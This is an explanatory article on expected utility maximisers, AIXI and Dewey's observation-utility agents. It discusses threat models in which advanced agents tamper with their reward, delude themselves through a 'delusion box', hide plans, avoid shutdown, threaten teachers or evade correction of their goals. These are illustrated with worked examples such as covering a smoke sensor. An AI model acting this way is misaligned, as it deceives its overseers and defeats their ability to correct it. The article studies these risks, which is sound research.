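# Can an expected utility maximiser be given any human goal? Utility functions over observations and the care they need

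## Agents, histories and expected utility

In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey argued that people could design an agent to maximise expected utility over its whole history of actions and observations, and that such an agent could bring about any set of human goals. He added that people's aims would conflict with the agent's only if they later stopped wanting those goals, and that designing its utility function and probabilities is crucial and hard.

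Most of the terms in that claim come from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and from a branch of AI theory about what an ideal agent would do with unlimited computing power. Economists and philosophers developed expected utility theory to explain how to choose when the result of each option is uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory mispredicts people's decisions in many real situations, but designers can program an artificial agent to follow it.

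### Actions, observations and the record of both

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts and observes. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent's interaction with the world as a series of numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and then receives an observation, such as a camera image. The history is the full record of these actions and observations, in order. The agent learns about the world only through its observations, so it cannot distinguish two situations that have produced the same history.

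The number of possible histories grows quickly. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations has four possible histories after one cycle and more than a million after ten. Much of machine learning avoids this growth by assuming that the current situation contains everything needed to predict the next one (the Markov property). Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do not make this assumption, because they want agents that can succeed in a very wide range of environments. The agent keeps its whole history because something that happened in the first cycle may matter in the last.

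A utility function is a rule that gives each possible history or outcome a number saying how good it is. The agent also needs a belief distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible future histories. With both in hand, it can work out the expected utility of an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × U(*h*)

The sum runs over every possible history *h*. P(*h* | *a*) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*h*) is the history's utility. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest weighted average.

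Suppose a garden robot operates for a single cycle, in which it either waters a plant or waits, and its camera then shows green or brown leaves. The robot gives green leaves a probability of 0.9 if it waters and 0.5 if it waits, and its utility function assigns 10 to green and 0 to brown. Watering has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and waiting has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot waters the plant.

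Because a history contains actions as well as observations, the utility function can also depend on the actions. If water is scarce, the designers might subtract 5 from the utility of every history in which the robot waters. The expected utility of watering is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4, and the robot waits. A wrong belief can produce the same behaviour with the original utilities. A robot that put the chance of green leaves without water at 0.95 would calculate an expected utility of 9.5 for waiting and 9 for watering, so it would leave the plant dry.

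Anyone who writes down a utility function for an agent has to decide how much better each outcome is than the next, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If walking dry and unencumbered has a utility of 10, walking dry with the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has only 4.

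### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which such numbers exist. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states that an agent's preferences meet four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. Like a temperature scale, that function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

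The axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* at least as good as *B*, then *C* is at least as good as *A*.
- Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into two lotteries leaves the preference between them unchanged.

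Philosophers dispute whether rational people must satisfy all four axioms. If someone's preferences do satisfy them, continuity lets us measure utility. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They are indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75.

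The theorem does not determine which utility function an agent should have. It starts from preferences that someone already holds and derives a utility function that represents them. A machine that has not been built has no preferences, so its designers must choose the utility function themselves, and the axioms rule out almost nothing they might choose. Both a miser and someone who would give up everything for strangers can satisfy all four axioms.

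The theorem also does not specify what the utility function ranges over. Its outcomes are placeholders, so they can be whole histories as well as the usual textbook prizes, such as a banana, a million dollars or death. If an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations and lives for a fixed number of cycles, there are finitely many possible histories, and the theorem applies directly to lotteries over them.

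It also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage removed this limitation in 1954 with a different set of axioms, from which he derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. These probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, so an agent can satisfy his axioms and still be badly wrong about the world.

An agent can also fit the description of a maximiser without being one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Lyle Zynda and other philosophers have objected that the same preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function also fit other descriptions, on which the agent does not maximise expected utility. This objection matters little for an agent whose designers program the calculation into it, but a good deal more for one whose behaviour comes from training.

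### AIXI

The best-known formal model of an agent that explicitly calculates expected utility is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter wanted an agent that could do well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. AIXI maximises reward, a number it receives in every cycle as part of its observation.

AIXI starts with every computable environment, each represented by a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations, including rewards. It discards programs whose output conflicts with the history so far and weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler environments count for more. It then looks ahead over all possible futures to the end of its life, averaging over the observations it might receive and assuming that it will take the best available action at each future choice. Hutter compares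 this alternation between averaging and choosing to a chess program's search through moves and replies. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, receives a new observation, and repeats the calculation.

Hutter fits this into a single line, here in slightly simplified form:

```
a_k = argmax   Σ    ...  max    Σ     [r_k + ... + r_m]  Σ  2^(-l(q))
       a_k  o_k r_k      a_m o_m r_m                     q
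```

The current cycle is *k* and the last is *m*. The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. The sum on the far right adds up the weights of all programs *q*, of length *l*(*q*), that would produce exactly this past and this imagined future. The expression in square brackets is the total reward still to come.

As a toy example of the look-ahead, suppose that only two programs remain, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 under either program. Pressing the right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 4 under the longer one. With one cycle left, the left button has an expected reward of 1 and the right button 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent presses left.

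With two cycles left, the agent instead tries the right button first. It would learn nothing from pressing left, and the best total it could then expect is 2. Pressing right reveals which world it is in. In the simpler world it gets nothing and then switches to the left button, for a total of 1. In the complicated world it presses right again, for a total of 8. The expected total from pressing right first is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore, because its look-ahead already counts the higher later rewards that information makes possible.

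Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent can earn a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average is taken over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights, although other agents can beat it in particular environments. Those weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, so the guarantee is relative to a choice of prior.

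Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculation requires knowing what every program eventually outputs, and there is no general way to determine whether a running program will ever produce its next symbol. Researchers have built approximations instead, including MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

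AIXI is useful here because it lets us reason about very capable agents without having to guess how they will work inside. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat it as an upper limit that increasingly capable systems might approach. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which governs engines but doesn't explain how to build one, and they concede that it has not been the main driver of modern AI. They also note a structural flaw in AIXI, which considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, and so cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts on. Conclusions drawn from AIXI are therefore least secure where an agent might alter or damage its own machinery.

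### Rewards, histories and states

Hutter writes the reward next to the observation, and Wyeth and Hutter call the pair a "percept". Treating the reward as a number contained in the observation is simpler, since both come from outside by the same route. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. For a robot, it might combine a battery reading with marks from a teacher. In both cases, something in the environment determines the number, and the agent receives it rather than computing it from a goal of its own. Among his questions about how an AIXI robot would behave in society, Hutter asks whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

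A reward maximiser scores a history by adding up the reward numbers in it and ignores everything else. The garden robot's reward might come from a button that the gardener presses when they see a healthy plant. Two histories with the same button presses get the same score, even if the camera showed green leaves throughout one and brown leaves throughout the other.

One can replace the sum of rewards in the bracket of Hutter's formula with any utility function over histories and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. Dewey proposed this kind of agent and named it an observation-utility maximiser. Its garden version could score the camera images themselves, the water used, or the order in which things happened. The reward maximiser is the special case in which the utility of a history equals the sum of its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter have worked out the mathematics of this wider class, partly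 because safety may require agents whose utility function a user can specify.

Under this generalisation, some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives conditions under which a reward maximiser always has one: the rewards are bounded, the weights on future rewards have a finite sum, and there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. For an agent that scores endless histories, Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, this means that two histories that agree for long enough must get nearly the same score. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/*n* for first pressing a button in cycle *n*, and 0 for never pressing it. Whichever cycle it chooses, pressing one cycle later would score higher, and never pressing would score nothing, so no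 policy is best.

The designer of a utility function over whole histories must also decide how to score a history that stops early. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. If the first cycle's reward has a weight of 1/2, the second's 1/4, and so on, always playing safe has an expected value of 1 and always taking the risk has an expected value of 2/3. This calculation counts rewards that never arrive as zero, but a utility function over whole histories has no such default.

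The third possibility is to score states of the world, for example by whether the plant is alive, regardless of what the camera shows or what the gardener presses. This is closer to how people usually describe what they want. But the agent receives only observations, and must use a learned world model to infer the state of the world from them. In AIXI's terms, two programs may differ in their inner workings and still produce identical output for the agent's whole life. A utility function over histories gives both the same score, while one over states can score them differently, provided that the designer can say which part of each program's inner workings corresponds to the plant.

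## The view that a maximiser can be given any human goal

Dewey made his argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper for that year's Artificial General Intelligence conference. The paper starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's forecast that machines more intelligent than people would repeatedly improve themselves. Dewey reasoned that the fate of human values would then depend on those machines' goals. He asked what kind of goal a designer should choose, and began by ruling out reward.

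### Why reward is the wrong goal

A reward maximiser does useful work only as a means to reward. The garden robot with the reward button waters the plant because watering leads to presses, which are its final goal. People who want a living plant must therefore ensure that keeping it alive remains the robot's best way to earn presses for as long as the robot runs.

Dewey argues that this gets harder as the agent gets more intelligent. A simple robot may know only one way to get the button pressed, but a more capable one might show the gardener a plastic plant, threaten the gardener, or press the button itself. The designers have to block each route before the robot finds it. Once the robot finds a route they missed, its interests conflict with the gardener's, because the gardener gains by closing the route and the robot gains by keeping it open. Dewey expected such conflicts to happen often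 between people and agents built to maximise reward.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the agent to a grizzly bear that performs tricks for fish until it realises that it can take the fish. For a computer program, the equivalent of the fish is the memory location that stores the reward. An agent that expects to seize that location one day has a reason to hide its plan and to avoid being switched off before then, so its behaviour could change long before it tampers with anything.

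### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's version

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) turned this worry into an argument with explicit assumptions. They consider an agent that has to learn where its reward comes from. People send it a large reward to signal that something in the world is good. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself the good thing, and no observation can refute that.

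Cohen and Hutter explained the reasoning with a thought experiment in an article for The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two explanations, that reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the first explanation, and the agent then tries to maximise the number the camera reads.

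The agent can then always use more energy to make the camera slightly safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. An agent whose only goal is future reward has no reason to stop, even when the remaining risk is one in a million. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave people without the energy they need to survive.

The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen discusses one by one in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

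- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its environment works, including where reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs. Cohen has designed a "pessimistic" agent for which this fails.
- It does not start with a strong bias against the camera explanation. A program that has only ever seen chess boards probably would, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell.
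- The test is cheap. It may not be for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards.
- Taking lasting control of the reward is possible for an agent with enough options. Cohen's counterexample is an agent sealed in a box with its human operator until the task ends.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen thinks developers could break these assumptions on purpose but are unlikely to do so by accident. He gives at most a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by careless developers would happen to break at least one of them.

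Critics have focused on the assumption about explanations, because an agent might collect a great deal of reward without thinking about reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what earns reward in each game and then pursue it. The example is persuasive for agents that must learn new tasks as they go, but weaker for agents that finish learning before anyone uses them. Cohen accepts that an agent that has stopped learning cannot run the test.

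The assumption about bias may be easier to break deliberately. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host of the podcast Hear This Idea asked whether trainers could cover the camera a few times and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the agent could adopt a slightly longer explanation, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "does not count" button. The explanation based on the box would stay as simple as before. Enough exceptions of this kind might make the camera explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen said he would like people to investigate whether that could work.

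### Replacing reward with a utility function

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser differs from a reward maximiser in one term, shown here in simplified notation:

```
Reward maximiser:
    a_k = argmax  Σ  P(h | past, a) × (r_k + ... + r_m)
             a    h

Observation-utility maximiser:
    a_k = argmax  Σ  P(h | past, a) × U(h)
             a    h
```

Here P is the probability of a whole history *h*, which includes the agent's later actions as well as its observations. Because U is part of the agent's program, a button press is just one more observation, and U can be defined to count it as strong evidence, weak evidence or no evidence.

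Dewey claimed that for "any set of human goals", some choice of U and P would produce an agent that pursues them. He did not claim that anyone knew how to find the right U, or that a roughly plausible one would be good enough. The formula also doesn't give the agent new abilities, so if nothing the agent can do would save the plant, the plant will die however well the designers wrote U.

He also specified that U must allow for sensors that fail. A "clear" reading from a smoke detector with a flat battery should count for very little. People also care about distant events that the agent will never observe directly, such as a fire at a relative's house in another town. U must include a way to infer these events from evidence that does reach the agent, such as a phone call.

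U must give different scores to any two outcomes that people value differently, and its scores must be in proportion to how much people care. A function that ranks the outcomes correctly can still lead to the wrong choice, as with the walker's umbrella.

Cohen doubts that anyone can write such a function. In his essay he points out that a history is only a string of actions and observations, so the programmer would have to know what each string implies about the world and how good that world is. He imagines a person scoring a history in which the agent's observations look normal but it has secretly started other programs to gain power for it. Nobody could expect that person to give the history the very low score it deserves.

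This is a serious objection to writing U by hand, and Dewey drew a similar conclusion. He then proposed value learners, agents that start out uncertain about the right utility function and treat their history as evidence about it. The objection does not apply to his claim that a suitable U exists.

### Would the agent rewrite its utility function?

Dewey argued that an agent able to change its own program would have no reason to replace its utility function, U, with one that gives every history the top score. The agent chooses each action by its current function. If it replaced U, it would later act on the new function, and the resulting histories would probably score badly on U. Replacing U therefore looks like a poor action when the agent is deciding whether to do it.

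Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested this reasoning mathematically. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will use in the next cycle. They measure success by the original function throughout. They then compare three agents, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

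- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its current function, but predicts that it will go on behaving as it does now whatever it changes.
- A "realistic" agent scores the future with its current function and correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would behave.

Their example is a chess program that communicates through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program has ten games left and wins each with a probability of 0.6. After the change, its utility would no longer depend on winning, and it would win each game with a probability of only 0.1.

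| Agent | Expected score without the change | Expected score with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident, or damage its own circuits without expecting any harm. The realistic agent keeps its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only turn itself into agents that act just as well by the original function. They call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, since the definition already contains most of what the proof needs.

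Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthen an earlier proof in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Their proof allows the agent to break ties in any way, and shows that its modifications are still harmless.

Dewey's agent is not hedonistic, because U stays fixed in its formula. Whether it is realistic or ignorant depends on P. If P correctly predicts what the agent would do with a different utility function, Dewey's argument holds. If P treats the agent's future behaviour as independent of its own program, the agent has no motive to rewrite U, but also no reason to avoid rewriting it.

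Cohen thinks the problem does not arise for agents that plan with a model of the world. He argues that if designers give such an agent its reward function, it has no need to model that function as something it could change, so it will not try to change it. This addresses the worry that the agent would want to change its reward function, but does not rule out accidents caused by the agent's ignorance.

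The proof also assumes that the agent always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) analyses agents that fall slightly short of this. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 unit of utility per cycle and values each cycle at 90% of the one before, so its whole future is worth at most 10. If its choices can fall short of the best by 0.01, then in the worst case it can lose the entire 10 within 67 cycles by modifying itself. A loss of 10 that lies 66 cycles ahead counts for less than 0.01 today, so the agent can overlook it.

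Mistakes in the utility function or the beliefs have different effects in their model. If the agent always picks the action it judges best, a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 per cycle makes it lose at most about 0.2 of the 10, however long it runs. An error of the same size in its beliefs makes it lose at most about 1.65. These are worst cases for an agent that can make any change to itself at any time, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that real agents would do so badly. But their result means that Dewey's argument is secure only for a perfect maximiser, which nobody can build for a complex world.

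An agent that protects its utility function will protect a bad one too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a small grid world of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects the function, and standing on certain other squares lets the agent change it.

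An ordinary reward maximiser sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current function, and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the squares that change the function. It also avoids the user so it can keep collecting rocks.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues list Dewey among the researchers who proposed that an agent judge the future by its current utility function, and they identify conditions that the method needs. One is that the function has no direct effect on the world. If people or machines can read an agent's goals, the agent may gain by adopting a more cooperative goal to win their trust. Dewey's argument covers only the ordinary case, in which rewriting U would change nothing except the agent's future behaviour.

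### False memories and covered sensors

Dewey gave a similar argument that an agent has no reason to edit its stored history to make it appear that it achieved its goal. U scores the histories that the agent expects to happen, and a false entry does not change what happened. The entry only leads the agent to choose later actions for a situation it is not in. If the garden robot recorded that it had watered the plant when it had not, it would leave the plant dry the next day. A robot that foresees this will keep its records accurate.

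The theorem of Everitt, Filan and colleagues indirectly supports this argument. In one version of their model, the agent can replace its policy, the rule that turns its history into actions. An agent with a false memory behaves as if it had switched to a worse policy, and a realistic agent does not make that switch.

Tampering with sensors is harder to rule out, because it changes the history itself. If the agent covers its smoke sensor, it will observe "clear". Dewey answered that the history also contains the agent's actions, so U can be designed to give no credit for a "clear" reading after the agent has covered the sensor.

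Here the argument depends entirely on how well the designers have written U. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover this case. Their realistic chess program will not change its utility function, but it might still alter the chessboard software so that it receives a winning score without winning. Other researchers have used an imagined device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them, to study the general problem.

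### The fire and the smoke sensor

A small example shows how much depends on U. An agent looks after a house where a fire is burning with probability 0.5. It can use the extinguisher, which puts out a fire 90% of the time, or cover the smoke sensor. The sensor is accurate when uncovered and always reads "clear" when covered. The agent acts once and then reads the sensor.

If it uses the extinguisher, the chance that the house ends up free of fire is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If it covers the sensor, the chance stays at 0.5. The table gives the score of each possible history for three agents.

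| Action and reading | Probability | Reward | Sound U | Careless U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinguish, "clear" | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Extinguish, "smoke" | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover, "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The reward maximiser earns 1 for a "clear" reading and 0 for "smoke". Its expected reward is 0.95 for extinguishing and 1 for covering the sensor, so it covers the sensor and lets any fire burn.

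The sound utility function gives each history the probability that the house is free of fire, given everything in that history. After the agent has covered the sensor, a "clear" reading carries no information, so the score is 0.5. Extinguishing scores 0.95, so the agent now prefers it. Covering the sensor scores no higher than doing nothing, which also leaves the house free of fire half the time.

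The careless function takes 5% off every "clear" reading, whatever the agent has done, because its designer knows that sensors sometimes fail. Extinguishing has an expected utility of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, while covering the sensor has 0.95. The agent therefore covers the sensor, just as the reward maximiser did, even though it is an observation-utility maximiser. Changing the discount does not help, because if every "clear" reading scores *c*, covering the sensor is worth *c* and extinguishing is worth 0.95*c*.

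This agent would also refuse to swap the careless function for the sound one if it were realistic in Everitt, Filan and colleagues' sense, since the sound function would make it uncover the sensor. Tětek and colleagues' reassuring result about slightly wrong utility functions doesn't apply here, because it covers only functions that are nearly right about every history. The careless function is 0.05 too low when the agent extinguishes the fire and reads "clear", but 0.45 too high when the agent covers the sensor.

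With these numbers, the agent uses the extinguisher if a covered sensor scores anything below 0.95, so the designer does not need to get that score exactly right. The margin is smaller if the extinguisher is less reliable. If it worked only 10% of the time, extinguishing would be worth 0.55, and an agent that scored a covered sensor at 0.6 would cover the sensor instead.

The example also simplifies the problem by including an action labelled "cover". A real robot's history would contain motor commands and camera images, and U would have to detect from these that the robot had blocked the sensor. It would also have to detect every other way of producing a false reading, including ways the designers had not thought of.

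### When people and the agent want the same thing

Dewey concluded that an observation-utility maximiser with people's own goals would not conflict with them unless they later stopped wanting those goals. If U rises and falls with how well people's wishes are met, neither side gains by thwarting the other. A reward maximiser could conflict with people even while their wishes stay the same, because it serves those wishes only to earn reward.

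The condition assumes that U captures the goals correctly. The family in the burning house never changes its mind about fire, but its interests conflict with the careless agent's from the start, because the family gains by uncovering the sensor and the agent gains by keeping it covered.

With the sound function, the conflict could begin later. Suppose the family starts cooking over an open fire in the garden, and U counts any fire on the property as a failure. The agent would put out every cooking fire and would have a reason to stop anyone who tried to reprogram it.

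## The view that the goal must be defined over a model of the world

Several researchers have concluded that designers should define an agent's goal over its world model. The garden robot would then score a future by what it believes about the plant rather than by what its camera shows. The argument began with a thought experiment about agents that can choose what they see.

### The delusion box

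Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper for the same 2011 conference as Dewey's. The box sits between the world and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action that affects the world and a small program for the box. The box runs this program on the observation the world produces and passes the result to the agent. The agent does not start out knowing about the box, but it can discover by experiment that some of its actions control what it observes. The box represents any shortcut that lets an agent control its own observations, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

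Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan ahead in the same way as AIXI but score the future differently:

- The reward-seeking agent scores each cycle by the reward in its latest observation.
- The goal-seeking agent scores 1 in the cycle when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each cycle of delay halves the value of that score.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
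- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to reach some distant cycle with the least probable history it can get, judged by its initial beliefs. An improbable history rules out many possible environments, so the agent will have learned a lot.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward in every cycle. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself the shortest string of observations that counts as success, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself monotonous observations it can always predict. The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from images it has written itself, and while it looks at them it cannot learn about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their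 results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs.

For the reward-seeking agent, they calculate how confident it must be that the box exists before it starts using it. Let P be that confidence, and let *r* be the average reward the agent expects from honest work in a world with a box, where the maximum reward is 1. If the agent uses the box, it can expect a reward of at least P × 1 per cycle, even if it gets nothing when the box turns out not to exist. If it works honestly, it can expect *r* in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without one. Using the box is therefore better once

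```
P  >  P × r + (1 − P) × 1

which rearranges to    P  >  1 / (2 − r)
```

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box once its confidence passes two thirds. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. These figures are upper limits because they rest on the assumption that honest work earns the full reward in every world without a box. If it earned 0.5 there too, a confidence above one half would be enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as the argument needs, so a higher *r* only delays the switch.

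The goal-seeking agent can switch much sooner. Suppose it needs ten cycles to reach its goal honestly and three to fake the observations. Success is worth 1/1024 after ten cycles and 1/8 after three, so the agent prefers the box once it assigns the box a probability above 1/128.

An agent that deludes itself may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter or delete the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent can give itself full reward for as long as it survives, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. The reward-seeking agent can also keep watch for threats, because it needs to falsify only the reward number, not the rest of its observation. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its view of the world, so it might first try to make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating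 threats.

### What actions add to observations

The result for the goal-seeking agent depends on Ring and Orseau's choice of a utility function that scores only observations. A real success and a faked one can contain the same observations, and then they get the same score. Dewey's U also takes into account the agent's actions, which include the program for the box. U can therefore give a low score to a history in which the robot programmed the box to show green leaves, so the argument does not show that every observation-utility maximiser would delude itself.

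The designers still have to write a U that detects when the agent is using the box. A list of forbidden actions would not be enough, because the same motor command might cover the camera in one world and turn on a tap in another. U must include a way to infer what the command did from the rest of the history, which requires something like a model of the world.

### Hibbard's recipe

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed putting such a model inside U. He objected that knowledge-seeking is too specialised a goal for most of the agents people will want to build. He looked instead at how people avoid deluding themselves. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by that belief. Watching a film that evening would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

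His recipe has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the hidden states of that model:

```
q0    =  the model q with the highest P(h | q) × P(q)

U(h)  =  Σ  P(z | h, q0) × u(h, z)
         z
```

In the first line, P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that model *q* would produce the observations in history *h*, given the agent's actions. P(*q*) is the model's probability before any evidence, which is higher for shorter models, as in AIXI. In the second line, *z* is one possible sequence of hidden states, such as the plant being alive on Monday and dead on Tuesday. The designers' function *u* scores each sequence together with the history, and U is the average of these scores, weighted by how probable the model makes each sequence.

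Suppose the garden robot gives the plant a 0.7 chance of being alive, and *u* is 1 for a living plant and 0 for a dead one. If the robot tapes a picture of green leaves over its camera, the image gives it no more information than the covered smoke sensor did, so U stays at 0.7 and the robot gains nothing.

Looking at the plant gains nothing either, unless the robot can act on what it sees. With a camera that is right 90% of the time, a green image would raise the probability from 0.7 to about 0.95 and a brown one would lower it to about 0.21, but the weighted average is still 0.7. If the robot can replace the plant with a cutting that survives 60% of the time, however, it would keep the plant after a green image and replace it after a brown one, for an expected utility of about 0.83. With its camera taped, it could do no better than 0.7, so it has a reason to keep the camera clear.

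### An example with a built-in delusion box

Hibbard tested the recipe on a very small environment, which we can picture as three switches. The agent observes the first and third switches and scores 1 whenever its guess matches the second. It can also overwrite both observations, which gives it a delusion box. The designers do not know what model the agent will learn, so they write the goal as a description, "the environment variable that is not observed".

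At each step, the second switch copies the first switch's previous position, and the third copies the second's. The first switch turns on if exactly one of the other two was on, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. As a result, the two visible switches usually run through a repeating sequence of seven steps. Two switches have only four combinations, too few to determine the position in that sequence, so the agent infers that there must be a third. If the agent overwrites its observations for a while and then stops, the sequence is usually at the step it would have reached anyway, so the agent can conclude that the real switches are separate from what it sees.

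Once the agent has learned this model, it does not use the box. While it watches the first switch, it always knows the second, which copies the first one step later. If it used the box to overwrite its observations, it would have to extrapolate, and the 1% errors would build up until its guesses were no better than chance. In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to predict a switch it can see. It scores 0.875 on average if it watches the switch and 0.5 if it keeps using the box.

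These are two examples rather than a theorem about a broad class of agents. In both, the agent scores by guessing accurately, which gives it an unusually direct reason to keep observing its environment. Hibbard also noted an exception, in which an agent with a perfect model of a fully predictable environment no longer needs to observe anything, so it would lose nothing by using the box.

### Why the recipe still gives a function of the history

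Hibbard's function scores hidden states, but its value depends only on the agent's history, because the agent computes the model from its history and the probabilities of the hidden states from the model and the history. Hibbard proved that for some practical kinds of model, an agent can do this calculation in finite time, at least approximately. His proposal is therefore a way to write Dewey's U, not an alternative to it, and it supports Dewey's claim that a suitable U could exist.

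The recipe also needs the history to include the agent's actions. Without them, the agent could not learn that some of its actions block its view, or account for this when it plans. Hibbard's result is therefore consistent with Ring and Orseau's, which concerns utility functions over observations alone.

U is therefore still limited in the way any function of the history is. When a living plant and a dead one fit the history equally well, *u* takes different values for them, but U is the average of those values.

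Hibbard distinguished three levels of prior knowledge that designers may have of the environment. If they know it completely, as with chess, they can program the model and define the goal in terms of it from the start. If they know nothing, they cannot define a model-based goal. Hibbard argued that other kinds of goal have the same problem, since even a reward signal is useful only if the designers know that it reliably indicates what the agent should do.

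The physical world falls between these extremes. Designers know that it contains people, businesses and pollutants, but they cannot program a complete model of it. Hibbard suggested that designers describe what they care about in words, images, recordings or numbers, and have the agent match these descriptions to parts of the model it learns. The agent would begin with a training goal that makes it learn about its environment, then switch to its real goal once its predictions were accurate enough.

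### Finding the goal in a learned model

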